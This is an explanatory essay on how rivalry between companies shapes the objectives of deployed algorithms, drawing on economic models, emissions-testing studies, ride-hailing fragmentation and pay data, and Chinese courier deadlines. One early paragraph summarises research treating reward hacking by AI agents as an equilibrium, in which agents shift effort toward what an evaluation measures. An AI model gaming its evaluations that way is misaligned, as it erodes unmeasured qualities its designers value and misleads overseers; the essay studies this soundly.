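# How competition between deployers changes what deployed AI systems optimize

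## What a deployed objective is and how rivalry can change it

Companies in ride-hailing, food delivery, online advertising, social media and retail let algorithms make many of their everyday decisions, such as which driver to send, what deadline to give a courier, how to order posts and when to change a price. Someone at the company must first choose a number for the algorithm to raise or lower. Competition between companies can affect that choice. A rival may lead a company to pick a narrower target or to push harder towards it, sometimes at the expense of people who aren't customers. Rivalry may also improve the service, or it may fade as the companies' algorithms learn not to compete for each other's customers.

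### The parts of an objective

A food delivery app's dispatch algorithm assigns each order to a courier with a deadline. The company behind the app is the *deployer* because it puts the algorithm into use and sets its target, whether its own engineers wrote the code or it bought the system from someone else. The *deployed objective* is the measurable quantity that the company tunes the running system to raise or lower, together with the limits it places on that system. For the app, this might be "keep the average delivery time and the cost per order low, and never set a deadline that a courier could meet only by speeding". The limit is as much a part of the objective as the delivery time, since without it the algorithm could set deadlines that require speeding.

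*Optimization pressure* is how hard the company pushes the system towards its objective. The company can increase it through heavier weights, fewer limits or more search for settings that score well. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI systems that do research, where two systems can share a scoring component but differ in how aggressively they search for high scores. According to the earlier work it reviews, the gap between the score and true quality widens as the pressure grows. A company can therefore change what its system does by changing the pressure, even if the objective stays the same.

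A *third party* is anyone the system harms or puts at risk, other than the customers the deployers compete for. Here the third parties are the courier and the pedestrian whom the courier nearly hits. *Slack* is profit or spare capacity that lets a company accept a worse score on its objective. An app with a comfortable margin can accept an average of 34 minutes when 30 is possible, but an app that loses money on every order probably can't.

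### Three ways a rival can act on it

Suppose a second app opens in the same city and promises dinner in 30 minutes. The first company can give more weight to whatever wins customers, so that its dispatch algorithm spends more per order to save a minute. It can remove limits that reduce its market share, such as a five-minute safety allowance in its deadlines that makes its app quote 35 minutes when the rival quotes 30. Or it can keep the formula the same and test and tune more, running weekly experiments until it finds the shortest deadlines couriers can meet. Any of these changes can happen without anyone deciding to endanger couriers.

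*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic explanation of why pushing to increase minutes can damage other things. In its model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. Tying pay to a measured task then pulls attention away from the unmeasured ones. One example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. Another is a builder whose client can measure punctuality but not care. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time.

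Holmstrom and Milgrom add that an employer who can't measure something can restrict the activities that compete with it instead of offering incentives for it. The app's rule against impossible deadlines works this way. It substitutes for a measure of safety, which nobody has, so deleting the rule would leave nothing in its place.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend the argument to AI agents. Let w be how much the designer cares about some quality, r the reward the evaluation gives for it, and λ (between 0 and 1) the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behavior. The agent then acts as if an evaluated quality had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, and an unevaluated one only (1 − λ)w. At λ = 0.8, an unevaluated quality keeps a fifth of its true weight. Because the agent's total effort is limited, it shifts effort towards whatever the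 evaluation covers. Wang and Huang call this inevitable, which holds under their assumptions that total effort is fixed and that the evaluation misses something the designer values.

Neither model includes rivals, and in both the person in charge suffers when the unmeasured task goes badly. But a delivery company may not suffer at all when a cyclist clips a pedestrian. We need a different model to see what rivalry does when the harm falls on someone else.

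### Two apps on a line

In the economist Harold Hotelling's classic model of competition, customers are spread evenly along a line of length 1, with a firm at each end. Here the firms are app A, at the left end, and app B, at the right. A customer's position stands for habit, taste or a membership already paid for. A customer at distance x from A bears a cost of 2x for using A and 2(1 − x) for using B, where 2 is the switching cost. Every customer orders exactly once.

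Each app chooses a delivery speed v, which adds v to the value of an order for the customer, costs the app 0.25v² to provide, and harms outsiders by 1.5v per order. For now, the margin on each order is fixed at 4. A's speed is a and B's speed is b.

The customer who is indifferent between the apps sits where a − 2x = b − 2(1 − x), which gives A a market share of

x = 1/2 + (a − b)/4.

A's profit is 4 times that share, minus 0.25a². One more unit of speed wins A another quarter of the customers, who bring in 1 at a margin of 4. The cost of speed rises at the rate 0.5a, so the gain and the cost balance at a = 2, whatever speed B chooses, as long as both apps still have customers. The same calculation applies to B, so the equilibrium, the state in which neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone, is v = 2 for both.

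Both apps now run at speed 2, and each still has half the market. Each earns 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1, whereas at speed zero each would have earned 4 × 1/2 = 2. Customers gain 2 and outsiders lose 1.5 × 2 = 3. The customers' gain offsets the firms' combined loss of 2, leaving a net loss of 3.

The apps don't stop because each would gain by speeding up alone and lose if only its rival did. If B stayed at zero while A went to 2, A would take the entire market and earn 4 − 1 = 3, which is more than 2. If A stayed at zero while B went to 2, A would earn nothing. All the extra revenue one app gets from speed is revenue the other loses. Economists call the part of a firm's gain that is only a rival's loss *business stealing*.

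If customers are less attached, with a switching cost of 1.6, an extra unit of speed wins 1/3.2 of the market instead of 1/4. At a margin of 4, that share is worth 1.25. Setting 0.5v = 1.25 gives a speed of v = 2.5. Profit per firm drops to about 0.44, and the harm to outsiders rises to 3.75. In general, speed equals the margin divided by the switching cost.

If one owner ran both apps, it would choose v = 0. Every customer orders once whatever the speed, so faster delivery would add costs without raising the owner's revenue above 4. This result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone orders once. If slow delivery led people to cook at home instead, a single owner would also pay for some speed, and its choice would differ less from the rivals' choices.

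### What changes when prices can move

If the apps also set their prices, at the same time as their speeds, competition cuts the margin from 4 to 2. When A raises its margin m slightly, it gains profit at a rate of 1/2 from its half of the market and loses profit at a rate of m/4 as customers leave. These rates are equal at m = 2. Each customer won from the rival is now worth half as much, so a unit of speed brings in 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. Setting that equal to 0.5v gives v = 1.

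The single owner who can set prices freely also chooses a speed of 1, but for a different reason. Speed v makes every order worth v more, so the owner can charge every customer v more without losing any. Running both apps at that speed costs 0.5v², and v − 0.5v² is greatest at v = 1.

| Market | Speed chosen | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, margin fixed at 4, switching cost 2 | 2 | 3 |
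| Two rivals, margin fixed at 4, switching cost 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| One owner, margin fixed at 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rivals, free prices | 1 | 1.5 |
| One owner, free prices | 1 | 1.5 |

Rivalry affects the objective most when deployers cannot respond by cutting prices. If the apps set their own prices, cutting the switching cost to 1.6 lowers the margin to 1.6 and leaves speed at 1, so customers benefit through cheaper dinners. If the margin is fixed, the same cut only raises speed. The fixed margin has to be high, because a regulator who set it below 2 would get less speed than a free market. The exact tie between rivals and a single owner also breaks if the apps must commit to a speed before they set prices, in which case the rivals choose only 2/3. Still, the direction is clear enough to justify a close look at products that are free to use, where there is no price to cut.

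The figure of 1.5 for the outsiders doesn't enter any of these derivations, so every firm would choose the same speed if that figure were 15. The single owner with a fixed margin does no harm only because speed is unprofitable, and the same owner does as much harm as the rivals once prices are no longer fixed.

Making the firms bear this cost can change that. If each app had to pay the 1.5v per order itself, with the fixed price unchanged, the rivals' choice would fall from 2 to about 0.29. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a similar market, in which several competing firms build on one provider's language model and bear the costs of its accidents through fines and lost reputation. Safety training lowers a firm's costs, which helps it win sales. Business stealing therefore encourages safety, and the competing firms generally invest more in it than would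 maximize the industry's total profit. The provider, which bears none of the accident costs, may still invest too little. Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

The fixed-price result can be good news if there are no outsiders. *Hospital Quality Competition*, by Brekke, Gravelle and colleagues, argues that hospitals with fixed prices can attract more patients only by raising quality. *Competition and quality in health care markets* reports that most theoretical work on competition under regulated prices predicts that rivalry raises quality. The same pressure produced v = 2, but here the patient benefits and there are far fewer bystanders.

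### Slack and conscience

The owners in the model care only about profit, but real owners often care about other things too. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) treats ethical conduct as something owners buy more of when they are richer. When rivals cut their costs by hiring children or bribing tax officials, prices fall, which lowers the honest owner's income and willingness to pay for staying honest. In the terms used above, competition reduces slack. An app owner who would give up 0.6 of profit to keep couriers safe can do so with a profit of 2 but not with a profit of 0.44.

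This channel works through falling prices, so letting prices move freely does not prevent it. It only affects owners who have a conscience, because an owner who cared only about money would cut the same costs without any rivals. Shleifer illustrates the mechanism with five cases (the others are executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial ventures of universities) but does not measure it in any of them. He is fairly optimistic about the long run because he thinks competition makes societies richer and richer societies demand better conduct.

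Other theorists disagree about how general the effect is, and theory alone won't settle the question. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) finds that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge their actions by the consequences, though it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and not-for-profits. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) shows that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by serving a niche, or if the wrongdoing provokes an emotional reaction.

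### Emissions testers with a rival down the road

Vehicle inspection is a real market close to the two-app model. Every car needs a test, the state sets the price, drivers want to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust are not customers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. A test cost about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Most stations also did repairs, so a regular customer was worth far more than the fee. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the next year.

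Bennett and colleagues counted the other emissions-testing stations within 0.2 miles of each one and compared pass rates, controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. Pass rates averaged 93% and were about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival. The difference is tiny per test, but they estimate that it amounts to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. Those passes can matter because a small share of very dirty cars causes much of the pollution.

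The supporting comparisons are more persuasive than the headline number. Stations that test only their own fleet, such as those of police departments and utilities, have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby stations. The effect appeared in cars from model years 1996 to 2000, which had a test that mechanics could cheat more easily, and almost vanished in newer cars. Newly opened stations reacted to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established stations did. Even so, the result is not definitively causal, because stations choose where to open.

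*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses a better experiment. In Chile the government decides how many inspection stations a town gets and caps the price through public tenders. Between 2015 and 2024 it let new competitors into 13 local markets, many of them small, and the paper tracks the same cars at the same stations before and after. Among cars at least ten years old, the pass rate for smog checks at existing stations rose by about 5 points from a base of 90%, so the stations turned away about half as many polluting cars as before. The rise began two quarters before the new competitor opened.

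Most of the effect came from the move from one firm to two, and further rivals added little. This would explain the small New York figure, since stations there already had plenty of competition and one more rival made hardly any difference. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, a crowded market, they also found almost no effect. Their estimates are smaller and noisier without an adjustment for each station's trend over time, so the exact figure of 5 points is somewhat uncertain.

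Their theory resembles the two-app model. Two stations share a fixed pool of drivers, and cheating carries a risk of losing the license, so both would earn more by staying honest, and a single owner of both would report truthfully. Unlike in the two-app model, honesty by both stations is also an equilibrium for a middle range of penalties, so in that range rivalry makes cheating possible but not inevitable. Chilean stations could have settled on honesty, but the evidence suggests they mostly didn't.

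### The attribution test

A company with rivals may do something harmful for reasons other than rivalry. Short deadlines, for example, save money for a monopolist too. The attribution test is to ask whether a firm with the same customers, technology and laws but no rivals would have made the same choice. In the two-app model with a fixed margin, the rivals choose a speed of 2 and the single owner chooses 0, so rivalry accounts for all of the speed. When prices can vary, the rivals and the single owner both choose 1, so rivalry accounts for none of it.

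In practice, there is rarely a single owner to compare against, so the comparison has to come from somewhere else. Chile is close to ideal because a sole local operator was observed there before and after a competitor arrived. New York's fleet stations are a decent substitute, because they do the same work for customers who can't leave. A merger can provide the reverse comparison, before and after competitors come under one owner. A chief executive's remark that "the competition made us do it" is much weaker evidence, because the company would like people to believe it whether or not it was true. A harm that a monopolist would also have caused fails the test, but it is still a harm and needs a remedy other than less competition.

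## Ride-hailing: Uber, Lyft and the cost of split networks

Uber and Lyft compete for the same riders on the same streets, but each keeps its own list of drivers. A request on one app can't reach a driver who is waiting on the other. This split makes cars drive further without passengers, and would do so even if both companies' algorithms worked perfectly and neither company had made its targets more aggressive.

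### From a request to a ride

When a rider enters a destination, the phone sends the pickup point and destination to the company's server, which returns a fare and an expected wait. If the rider accepts, a dispatch algorithm offers the trip to a nearby idle driver, who can accept or decline. The driver drives the empty car to the pickup point, takes the rider to the destination and is then idle there.

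The company sets the rider's fare and the driver's pay and keeps the difference. The share of the fare that it keeps is the *take rate*. In New York in 2019, driver pay was a rate per minute plus a rate per mile, multiplied by a surge factor at busy times. Uber has since switched many markets to an algorithm that sets pay trip by trip, so the fare and the driver's pay can now change independently.

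Uber and Lyft don't publish their exact dispatch objectives, but shorter pickups would help meet almost any plausible objective, since the rider waits less and the driver is free again sooner. However, each company's algorithm can shorten pickups only by matching riders and drivers on its own network.

On a hypothetical street that takes ten minutes to drive, Ana orders an Uber two minutes from the west end, and Ben orders a Lyft eight minutes from the same end. The only idle Uber driver is one minute from Ben, at minute 7, and the only idle Lyft driver is one minute from Ana, at minute 3. Each company's algorithm can send only its own driver, so each driver travels five minutes to the farther rider. Together they drive empty for ten minutes, when a shared dispatch system would have needed only two.

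### Spare cars and return trips

Two lists also need more cars standing by. Kondor, Bojic and colleagues (2022), in *The cost of non-coordination in urban on-demand mobility*, simulated fleets with 21 days of real taxi trips from each of five cities. They required every operator to reach 95% of its passengers within five minutes. The fleet an operator needs then follows a simple rule,

fleet = A × trips + B,

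where A and B depend on the city. The first term covers cars that are busy, and B is the reserve of idle cars that keeps one within reach of any address. A small operator needs the same reserve as a large one, so a city with m operators needs mB idle cars instead of B.

Each additional operator raises the total number of cars needed by about 3% in Manhattan, where trips are dense and the reserve is small relative to the busy fleet. The increase is 8% in Singapore and 67% in Curitiba, a Brazilian city with far sparser demand. The smallest operator needs the most extra cars for its size. If three companies in Singapore held 50%, 35% and 15% of the trips, they would need 8%, 16% and 48% more cars respectively than their share of a single fleet. This gives the largest company a cost advantage regardless of how good its algorithm is.

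Splitting riders between companies can also make more cars return empty. Suppose 100 people an hour ride from downtown to the airport and 100 ride back. One company could fill every car in both directions. If riders choose between two companies at random, Uber might get 55 of the outbound trips and 45 of the inbound ones. Uber would then have ten spare cars at the airport while Lyft had ten spare cars downtown, and all twenty would have to cross the city empty. When traffic runs mostly one way, as in a morning rush, most cars would have to return empty even with a single company, so the split doesn't add empty trips.

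*The Price of Fragmentation in Mobility-on-Demand Services* (Séjourné, Samaranayake and Banerjee, 2017) proves that, as a market grows, the extra empty driving vanishes in the one-way case but grows with the square root of the number of trips in the balanced case, though it still shrinks as a share of all driving. This model and the one by Kondor and colleagues both fix demand in advance and leave out *multi-homing*, the use of two or more rival platforms at once. If most drivers kept both apps open, Ana would get the Lyft driver next to her through that driver's Uber app.

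### New York's two networks in 2019

Rosaia (2024), in *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium*, found that New York drivers mostly did not keep both apps open. From mid-May to mid-July 2019, Rosaia imitated riders with a grid of virtual phones that requested quotes from two platforms' servers every few seconds. Each reply contained the fare, the wait and the positions of the eight nearest idle drivers. The grid was dense enough that every idle driver appeared in at least one reply, across an area with about 75% of the city's ride-hailing trips. Rosaia combined these records with the city's public trip data.

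An average square kilometer held 42 working drivers. Of these, 22 had a passenger, 5 were on their way to a pickup and 15 were idle, so drivers carried passengers only 53% of the time. The share was 56% on the larger platform, which had three-quarters of the trips, and 46% on the smaller one. This gap fits the finding that splitting the market hurts a small network more. Fares on the two platforms were almost identical, at a little over $19 a trip.

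Much of the empty time would exist whoever owned the platforms. New York's yellow taxis had passengers only 42% of the time before the apps arrived. On a weekday morning, about 1,700 more passengers an hour travel into Midtown than out of it, so about as many drivers have to leave empty. Idle drivers are also useful, since doubling their density halves waiting times.

To count drivers using both apps at once, Rosaia looked for pairs of tracks, one on each platform, that moved through the same places at the same times. About 4.5% of idle drivers matched. That figure is probably too high, because the same test matched 1.7% of tracks within a single platform, where two tracks can't belong to one person. Half of all drivers worked for both companies at some point in July 2019, but they switched between the apps instead of running them together.

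Drivers told Rosaia that they waited only around ten minutes between trips and that running both apps was a nuisance. The apps often delivered requests only while open on the main screen, so a driver needed two phones or a paid third-party tool. The head of the largest such tool said that the platforms put up barriers against it. The platforms also paid bonuses for consecutive trips and reserved "pro" status for drivers who accepted at least 85% of requests. A monopolist might also want high acceptance rates, but it would have no reason to block software that connects drivers to a rival, so at least that practice passes the attribution test.

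### One owner, or one shared list

Rosaia then built a model of the city in which each platform sets fares and driver pay for every route and hour. Riders respond to price and waiting time, and drivers decide when, where and for whom to work. Rosaia estimated how much weight the platforms place on profit by finding the weight that reproduces their actual markups.

In the version that *Econometrica* published in 2025, Rosaia estimates that market power and split networks together cost New York $176 million a year and waste 21% of the traffic that drivers generate. Both figures are relative to an ideal planner who could coordinate everyone and set the best possible fares. In the 2024 draft, which had a similar total, market power accounted for slightly under a third of the loss and split networks for the rest.

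The attribution test requires a single owner, and a merger is the closest thing to that here. In the simulation, a merger reduces traffic by 8%, raises fares by 4% and costs riders $77 million a year. So rivalry causes some of the empty driving, but more than half of the waste would remain under one owner, and the rivalry that causes the rest also keeps fares lower. The 2024 draft found that a merger would do the most harm in dense areas, where fares would rise most, and would improve efficiency most in sparse areas.

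The other option is *interoperability*, under which the companies stay separate and set their own prices but share all their idle drivers. This cuts wasteful traffic by 6% and leaves riders $63 million a year better off. It achieves most of the efficiency of a merger without creating a monopoly.

Rosaia's estimate for interoperability is larger than the 3% that Kondor and colleagues found in Manhattan, but the two don't conflict. Rosaia's estimate also covers parts of Brooklyn, Queens and the Bronx, where trips are sparser, and it measures traffic instead of the number of cars. In *Dissolving the Segmentation of a Shared Mobility Market*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2022) also tested ways for rival platforms to cooperate, using New York trips and cars that could take several passengers at once. Their designs cut total miles by 6% and waiting times by 5.4%. The simulation assumes that nobody multi-homes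 to begin with, so it slightly overstates the benefit of cooperation.

Empty cars also delay everyone else on the road. Vignon, Yin and Ke (2022) model competition between an app and a street-taxi company in *Regulating the ride-hailing market in the age of uberization*. A single owner of both takes some of the congestion into account because it slows its own cars. Separate owners have less reason to do so, and congestion can become quite severe. In their model, a regulator can fix this by controlling only the commission each company earns per trip.

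### Why a shared list might lengthen waits

The case for interoperability depends on someone still paying for enough idle drivers. In *A Theory of Multihoming in Rideshare Competition*, Bryan and Gans (2018) let companies choose how many idle drivers to keep. Their model has a company at each end of a line, like the two-app model of the previous section, but distance now stands for waiting time. A company can pay for "idleness", which covers a stretch of the line with waiting drivers so that riders there get a car at once. The table gives the length of that stretch on each side when a stretch of length *x* costs *x*² and a unit of waiting costs a rider 1.

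| Market | Idleness chosen |
|---|---|
| One company | 1/2 |
| Two companies, only drivers use both | 1/4 |
| Two companies, only riders use both | 1/6 |
| Two companies, nobody uses both | 1/8 |
| Two companies, everybody uses both | 0 |

The monopolist keeps the most idle drivers because it charges everyone the same fare, and that fare can't exceed what the worst-placed rider will pay. Shortening that rider's wait lets it charge every rider more. When everybody uses both apps, each company's idle drivers serve the rival's riders as well as its own. All riders then take the cheaper app, so neither company can earn anything by paying drivers to wait. Fares fall to cost, and riders wait longer.

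This seems to contradict Kondor and colleagues, who found that splitting a market requires more idle cars, but they hold service quality fixed at a five-minute wait, whereas Bryan and Gans let competition lower it. When only one side of the market multi-homes, idleness is lower than under monopoly but higher than with two companies and no multi-homing.

Bryan and Gans show that monopoly or any of the three kinds of multi-homing can be best for society, depending on how dense the city is and how much riders dislike waiting. They call their zero-idleness result extreme, since real riders and drivers will never all use both apps. Rosaia's model uses actual behavior in New York, so it is better evidence of how much waits would lengthen, and it finds that riders would be better off overall. The 2024 draft also found that the two platforms would together earn more under interoperability. They haven't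 adopted it, which suggests that the larger one values having the bigger list, or that neither wants to share drivers it has spent money to attract.

### Driver pay in Britain

Neither model can show whether drivers earn less. Bryan and Gans assume fixed wages, and Rosaia assumes that new drivers keep joining until weekly earnings, net of what drivers could earn in other work, return to their original level. The best data on pay come from the drivers themselves.

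For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange to collect Uber's records for 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They used British data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Uber used to take a fixed 25% of each fare in Britain. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, under which the fare and the driver's pay vary separately with location, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

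Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell by 14%, from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. These figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs, and count all the time a driver spends logged in and ready to work. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger, and by that measure pay fell by 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the loss came from longer unpaid waits. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

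Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole two-year period, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The median take rate rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. Uber took a higher percentage of the fare on more expensive trips. Binns said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025) that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute".

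Uber replies that take rates of nearly 50% are "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its overall share has been stable for years. Binns and colleagues confirm the point about the average, since the mean take rate in their data stayed at 25%. The median can be higher than the mean because Uber takes a small share of some trips and loses money on others. If it keeps 29% of two fares and 17% of a third, the mean is 25% and the median is 29%.

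Uber can keep more money even when its percentage is stable. The amount it kept per hour of driving, before its own running costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 after it introduced dynamic pricing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Uber because the earlier period includes the pandemic and a stretch when its commission was only 20%.

The drivers in the sample had volunteered through a campaigning organization, so they may have been unhappier than most. Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay and waiting, because demand and the number of drivers were changing too. Drivers at their workshop complained that many new drivers had joined, which would lengthen waits under any pricing system.

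### Driver pay in the United States

The United States allows a better comparison because Uber changed driver pay there in stages. It replaced fixed rates with algorithmic pay in some states in March 2022 and in more that September, while others kept fixed rates. *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026), a preliminary draft, compares the two groups using 1.9 million trips by 647 drivers. Where pay became algorithmic, fares fell by $2.88 a trip and drivers waited about 1.6 minutes less between trips. In Britain, both fares and waiting times rose.

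Pay per trip also fell, but the draft's estimates range from $0.69 to $2.41 depending on the method, and the simplest one, $0.76, is not statistically significant. An average trip in the data lasts 16.2 minutes, pays $16.22 and follows a 17.4-minute wait. If the wait shrinks by 1.6 minutes, a driver fits more trips into an hour, so hourly pay falls only if pay per trip drops by more than about $0.77. Drivers therefore lose nothing per hour at the low end of Kala's estimates and about a tenth of their hourly pay at the high end. In the raw trends, hourly earnings dipped after the switch in the affected markets and kept rising elsewhere, which is a reason to take the higher estimates seriously.

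Kala also found that drivers who rarely turned down trips lost more than choosy ones, by about 11 cents a trip for every 10-percentage-point difference in rejection rates. Pay for similar trips also became more unequal between drivers in the markets that switched. Kala attributes this to the algorithm learning the least each driver will accept and offering something close to it. In a two-period model, Uber first makes an offer low enough that only drivers with modest demands accept, then uses drivers' answers to set each one's pay in the second period. A driver who anticipates this can gain by rejecting a decent offer in the first period.

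The evidence is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Kala can't see the offers that drivers rejected, and Uber made several other changes at the same time. It began showing drivers the fare before they accepted and gave them new tools for choosing trips, and either change could have shortened waits. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' past behavior. He was describing personalized pay, but he didn't say that the right price was the lowest one.

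### Rivalry or market power?

The learning process in Kala's model involves one company, one driver and no rival. A monopolist would profit from it at least as much as Uber does, since its drivers would have no other app to work for. In theory, then, personalized pay fails the attribution test. A competing app should protect drivers, because a driver with a better offer from Lyft can refuse a low one from Uber. That protection is weak if nearly all drivers look at one app at a time, and the bonuses and technical obstacles that discourage multi-homing weaken it further. Drivers in Kala's data who also worked for Lyft earned no more per Uber trip than the others.

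The British figures also look more like the result of market power than of rivalry. Tougher competition for riders should have reduced what Uber keeps from an hour of driving, but that amount rose. In the American data, the money drivers lost seems to have gone largely to riders, since fares fell by more than drivers' pay did. Competition for riders could produce that result at drivers' expense, but a monopolist whose labor became cheaper would also cut fares somewhat to sell more rides. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing cities where Uber faces strong rivals with cities where its rivals are weak, which neither study does.

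Riders now face personalized prices too. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, an investigation from June 2026, found that Uber and Lyft use algorithms to charge different people very different fares for the same trips. A company can overcharge someone only if that person won't check the other app, and Guo and colleagues report that just 9% or so of American customers used more than one platform in May 2020. So large differences in fares suggest that rivalry is weak where it should matter most. They don't settle the question, because companies can also use personal discounts to win over a rival's customers. (Whether pricing algorithms can learn to avoid undercutting each other is a separate question, which the section on pricing algorithms takes up.)

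### A rival that doesn't hire drivers

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has recently made competition for riders much stronger in a few cities. The data firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis take 15% of spending on rides in Los Angeles and San Francisco and 16% in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, on the Russian technology site iXBT). Drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the data company Gridwise (reported in Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*). A drivers' union in Atlanta blames Waymo for falling pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*).

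The Los Angeles figures are more informative than the union's statement, which is a complaint rather than a measurement. But lower total pay combined with fewer hours could leave hourly pay unchanged, and a comparison over time can't separate Waymo's effect from the effects of other changes in the city. Still, a company that took 15% of the market without hiring any drivers probably had some effect on them.

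Waymo competes for riders but not for drivers, so it doesn't put the upward pressure on driver pay that a new rival usually does. Uber's drivers would also lose trips to robotaxis if Uber owned them and had no rivals, so the harm to drivers comes from automation as much as from competition. Competition may make drivers lose those trips sooner, because an established company with a comfortable margin has less reason to hurry, but the evidence from Los Angeles can't show how much sooner.

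Waymo's cars form another separate network. Its California fleet completed a record 1.53 million or so driverless rides in September 2026, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half the miles it drives carry no passenger. Uber can leave much of the cost of waiting to its drivers, who are not paid for that time. Waymo has no drivers and still runs this many empty miles even though it pays for them itself, apart from the delay they cause other road users.

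## Delivery apps: courier deadlines and subsidy wars in China and India

Delivery couriers, like Uber drivers, get their jobs from an algorithm, but each delivery also has a deadline, and a courier who misses it loses money. In China, these deadlines became much shorter between 2016 and 2019, while the apps Meituan and Ele.me were competing for the market, and many couriers broke traffic laws to meet them. In 2025 a new competitor entered and the apps competed heavily again, this time mainly with coupons. Competition clearly caused the coupons, but its role in shortening the deadlines is much harder to establish.

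### How a courier gets a deadline

The Chinese magazine Renwu spent six months on its investigation "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", published in September 2020 and translated into English by Chuang (2020). Its reporters talked to about 30 couriers, as well as station managers, police officers and researchers, and collected public statements by Meituan's engineers.

When a customer orders dinner, the dispatch algorithm looks for the closest courier with the most direct route. It then adds other orders until the courier has a batch of three to five. Batching saves money because a second meal for the same street adds very little riding, but it makes the calculation much harder. Three orders mean six stops, which a courier can make in 90 sequences (6!/2³) if each pickup comes before its delivery. Five orders mean ten stops and 113,400 sequences (10!/2⁵). Meituan's algorithm can match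 10,000 orders with 10,000 couriers in about a second.

To set a deadline, the company must predict how long the kitchen, the ride and the last few meters to the customer's door will take. Meituan's engineers studied how fast couriers travel by elevator in tall buildings. Kitchens are harder to predict, and one courier waited 40 minutes for a soup that nobody had started cooking. The deadline generally stays the same when the food is late. If a 30-minute deadline allows 12 minutes for the kitchen, 15 for the ride and 3 for the elevator, and the food takes 18 minutes, the courier has 9 minutes left for a 15-minute ride.

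Customers and couriers see different times. In one pair of screenshots printed in Renwu, the customer's app gave 19:12 as the expected arrival and the courier's app gave 19:45 as the deadline. The earlier time helps win the order, but the courier then meets a customer who thinks the food is half an hour late.

A part-time courier who was a minute late lost half the fee for that order. One part-timer could earn a weekly bonus of 220 yuan for delivering 200 orders, but only if at least 97% arrived on time, which allowed six late deliveries. Full-time couriers belonged to local stations, and too many late orders cut the income of everyone at the station, including the manager. Each year, the stations in the bottom tenth of their region risked losing their contracts.

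### Can speeding shorten the next deadline?

Couriers who speed may be causing the algorithm to set shorter deadlines. Suppose it sets each deadline two minutes above the average recorded time for similar trips, and couriers aim to arrive three minutes early because late deliveries bring heavy penalties. With a deadline of 32 minutes they take 29, so the next deadline is 31. They then take 28, and the deadline drops to 30. It keeps falling by a minute with each update until couriers can't ride any faster.

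If the company added four minutes instead of two, the deadlines would start to rise. It could also discard every trip too quick to have been legal. So the loop depends on the company's choices, and it would work the same way in a city with only one app.

Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) describes such a "vicious cycle", and Renwu also attributes part of the pressure on couriers to their own data. Neither report shows how an illegally fast trip changed a later deadline. The companies' algorithm teams refused to discuss it with Renwu, and a Meituan engineer called the information a trade secret.

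Couriers sped, Meituan used records of past orders to make predictions, and deadlines got shorter. It is plausible but undocumented that the speeding shortened the deadlines through those predictions. Some of the cuts look more like decisions by managers. Jin Zhuangzhuang, who ran a Meituan station for three years, remembers receiving three separate notices to speed up. A model that learned continuously from couriers would probably have made many small cuts, although managers could have consulted the same data before each notice.

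### What happened on the roads

Jin told Renwu that the longest time allowed for a 3 km delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. A Beijing courier for Ele.me also saw the limit for 2 km drop from 32 minutes to 30 in October 2019. Across the industry, average delivery times fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019.

Some of that improvement may have come from better routes. But a courier in Shanghai estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic law, and another rode against the traffic on almost every trip to save about five minutes. Meituan's navigation sometimes directed couriers against the traffic, in one case for nearly two kilometers. A blogger who tried the job for a few days found that this happened because the app was giving her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and calculating her time from them. The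 system's objective didn't require routes to follow the direction of traffic, a requirement any courier could have pointed out.

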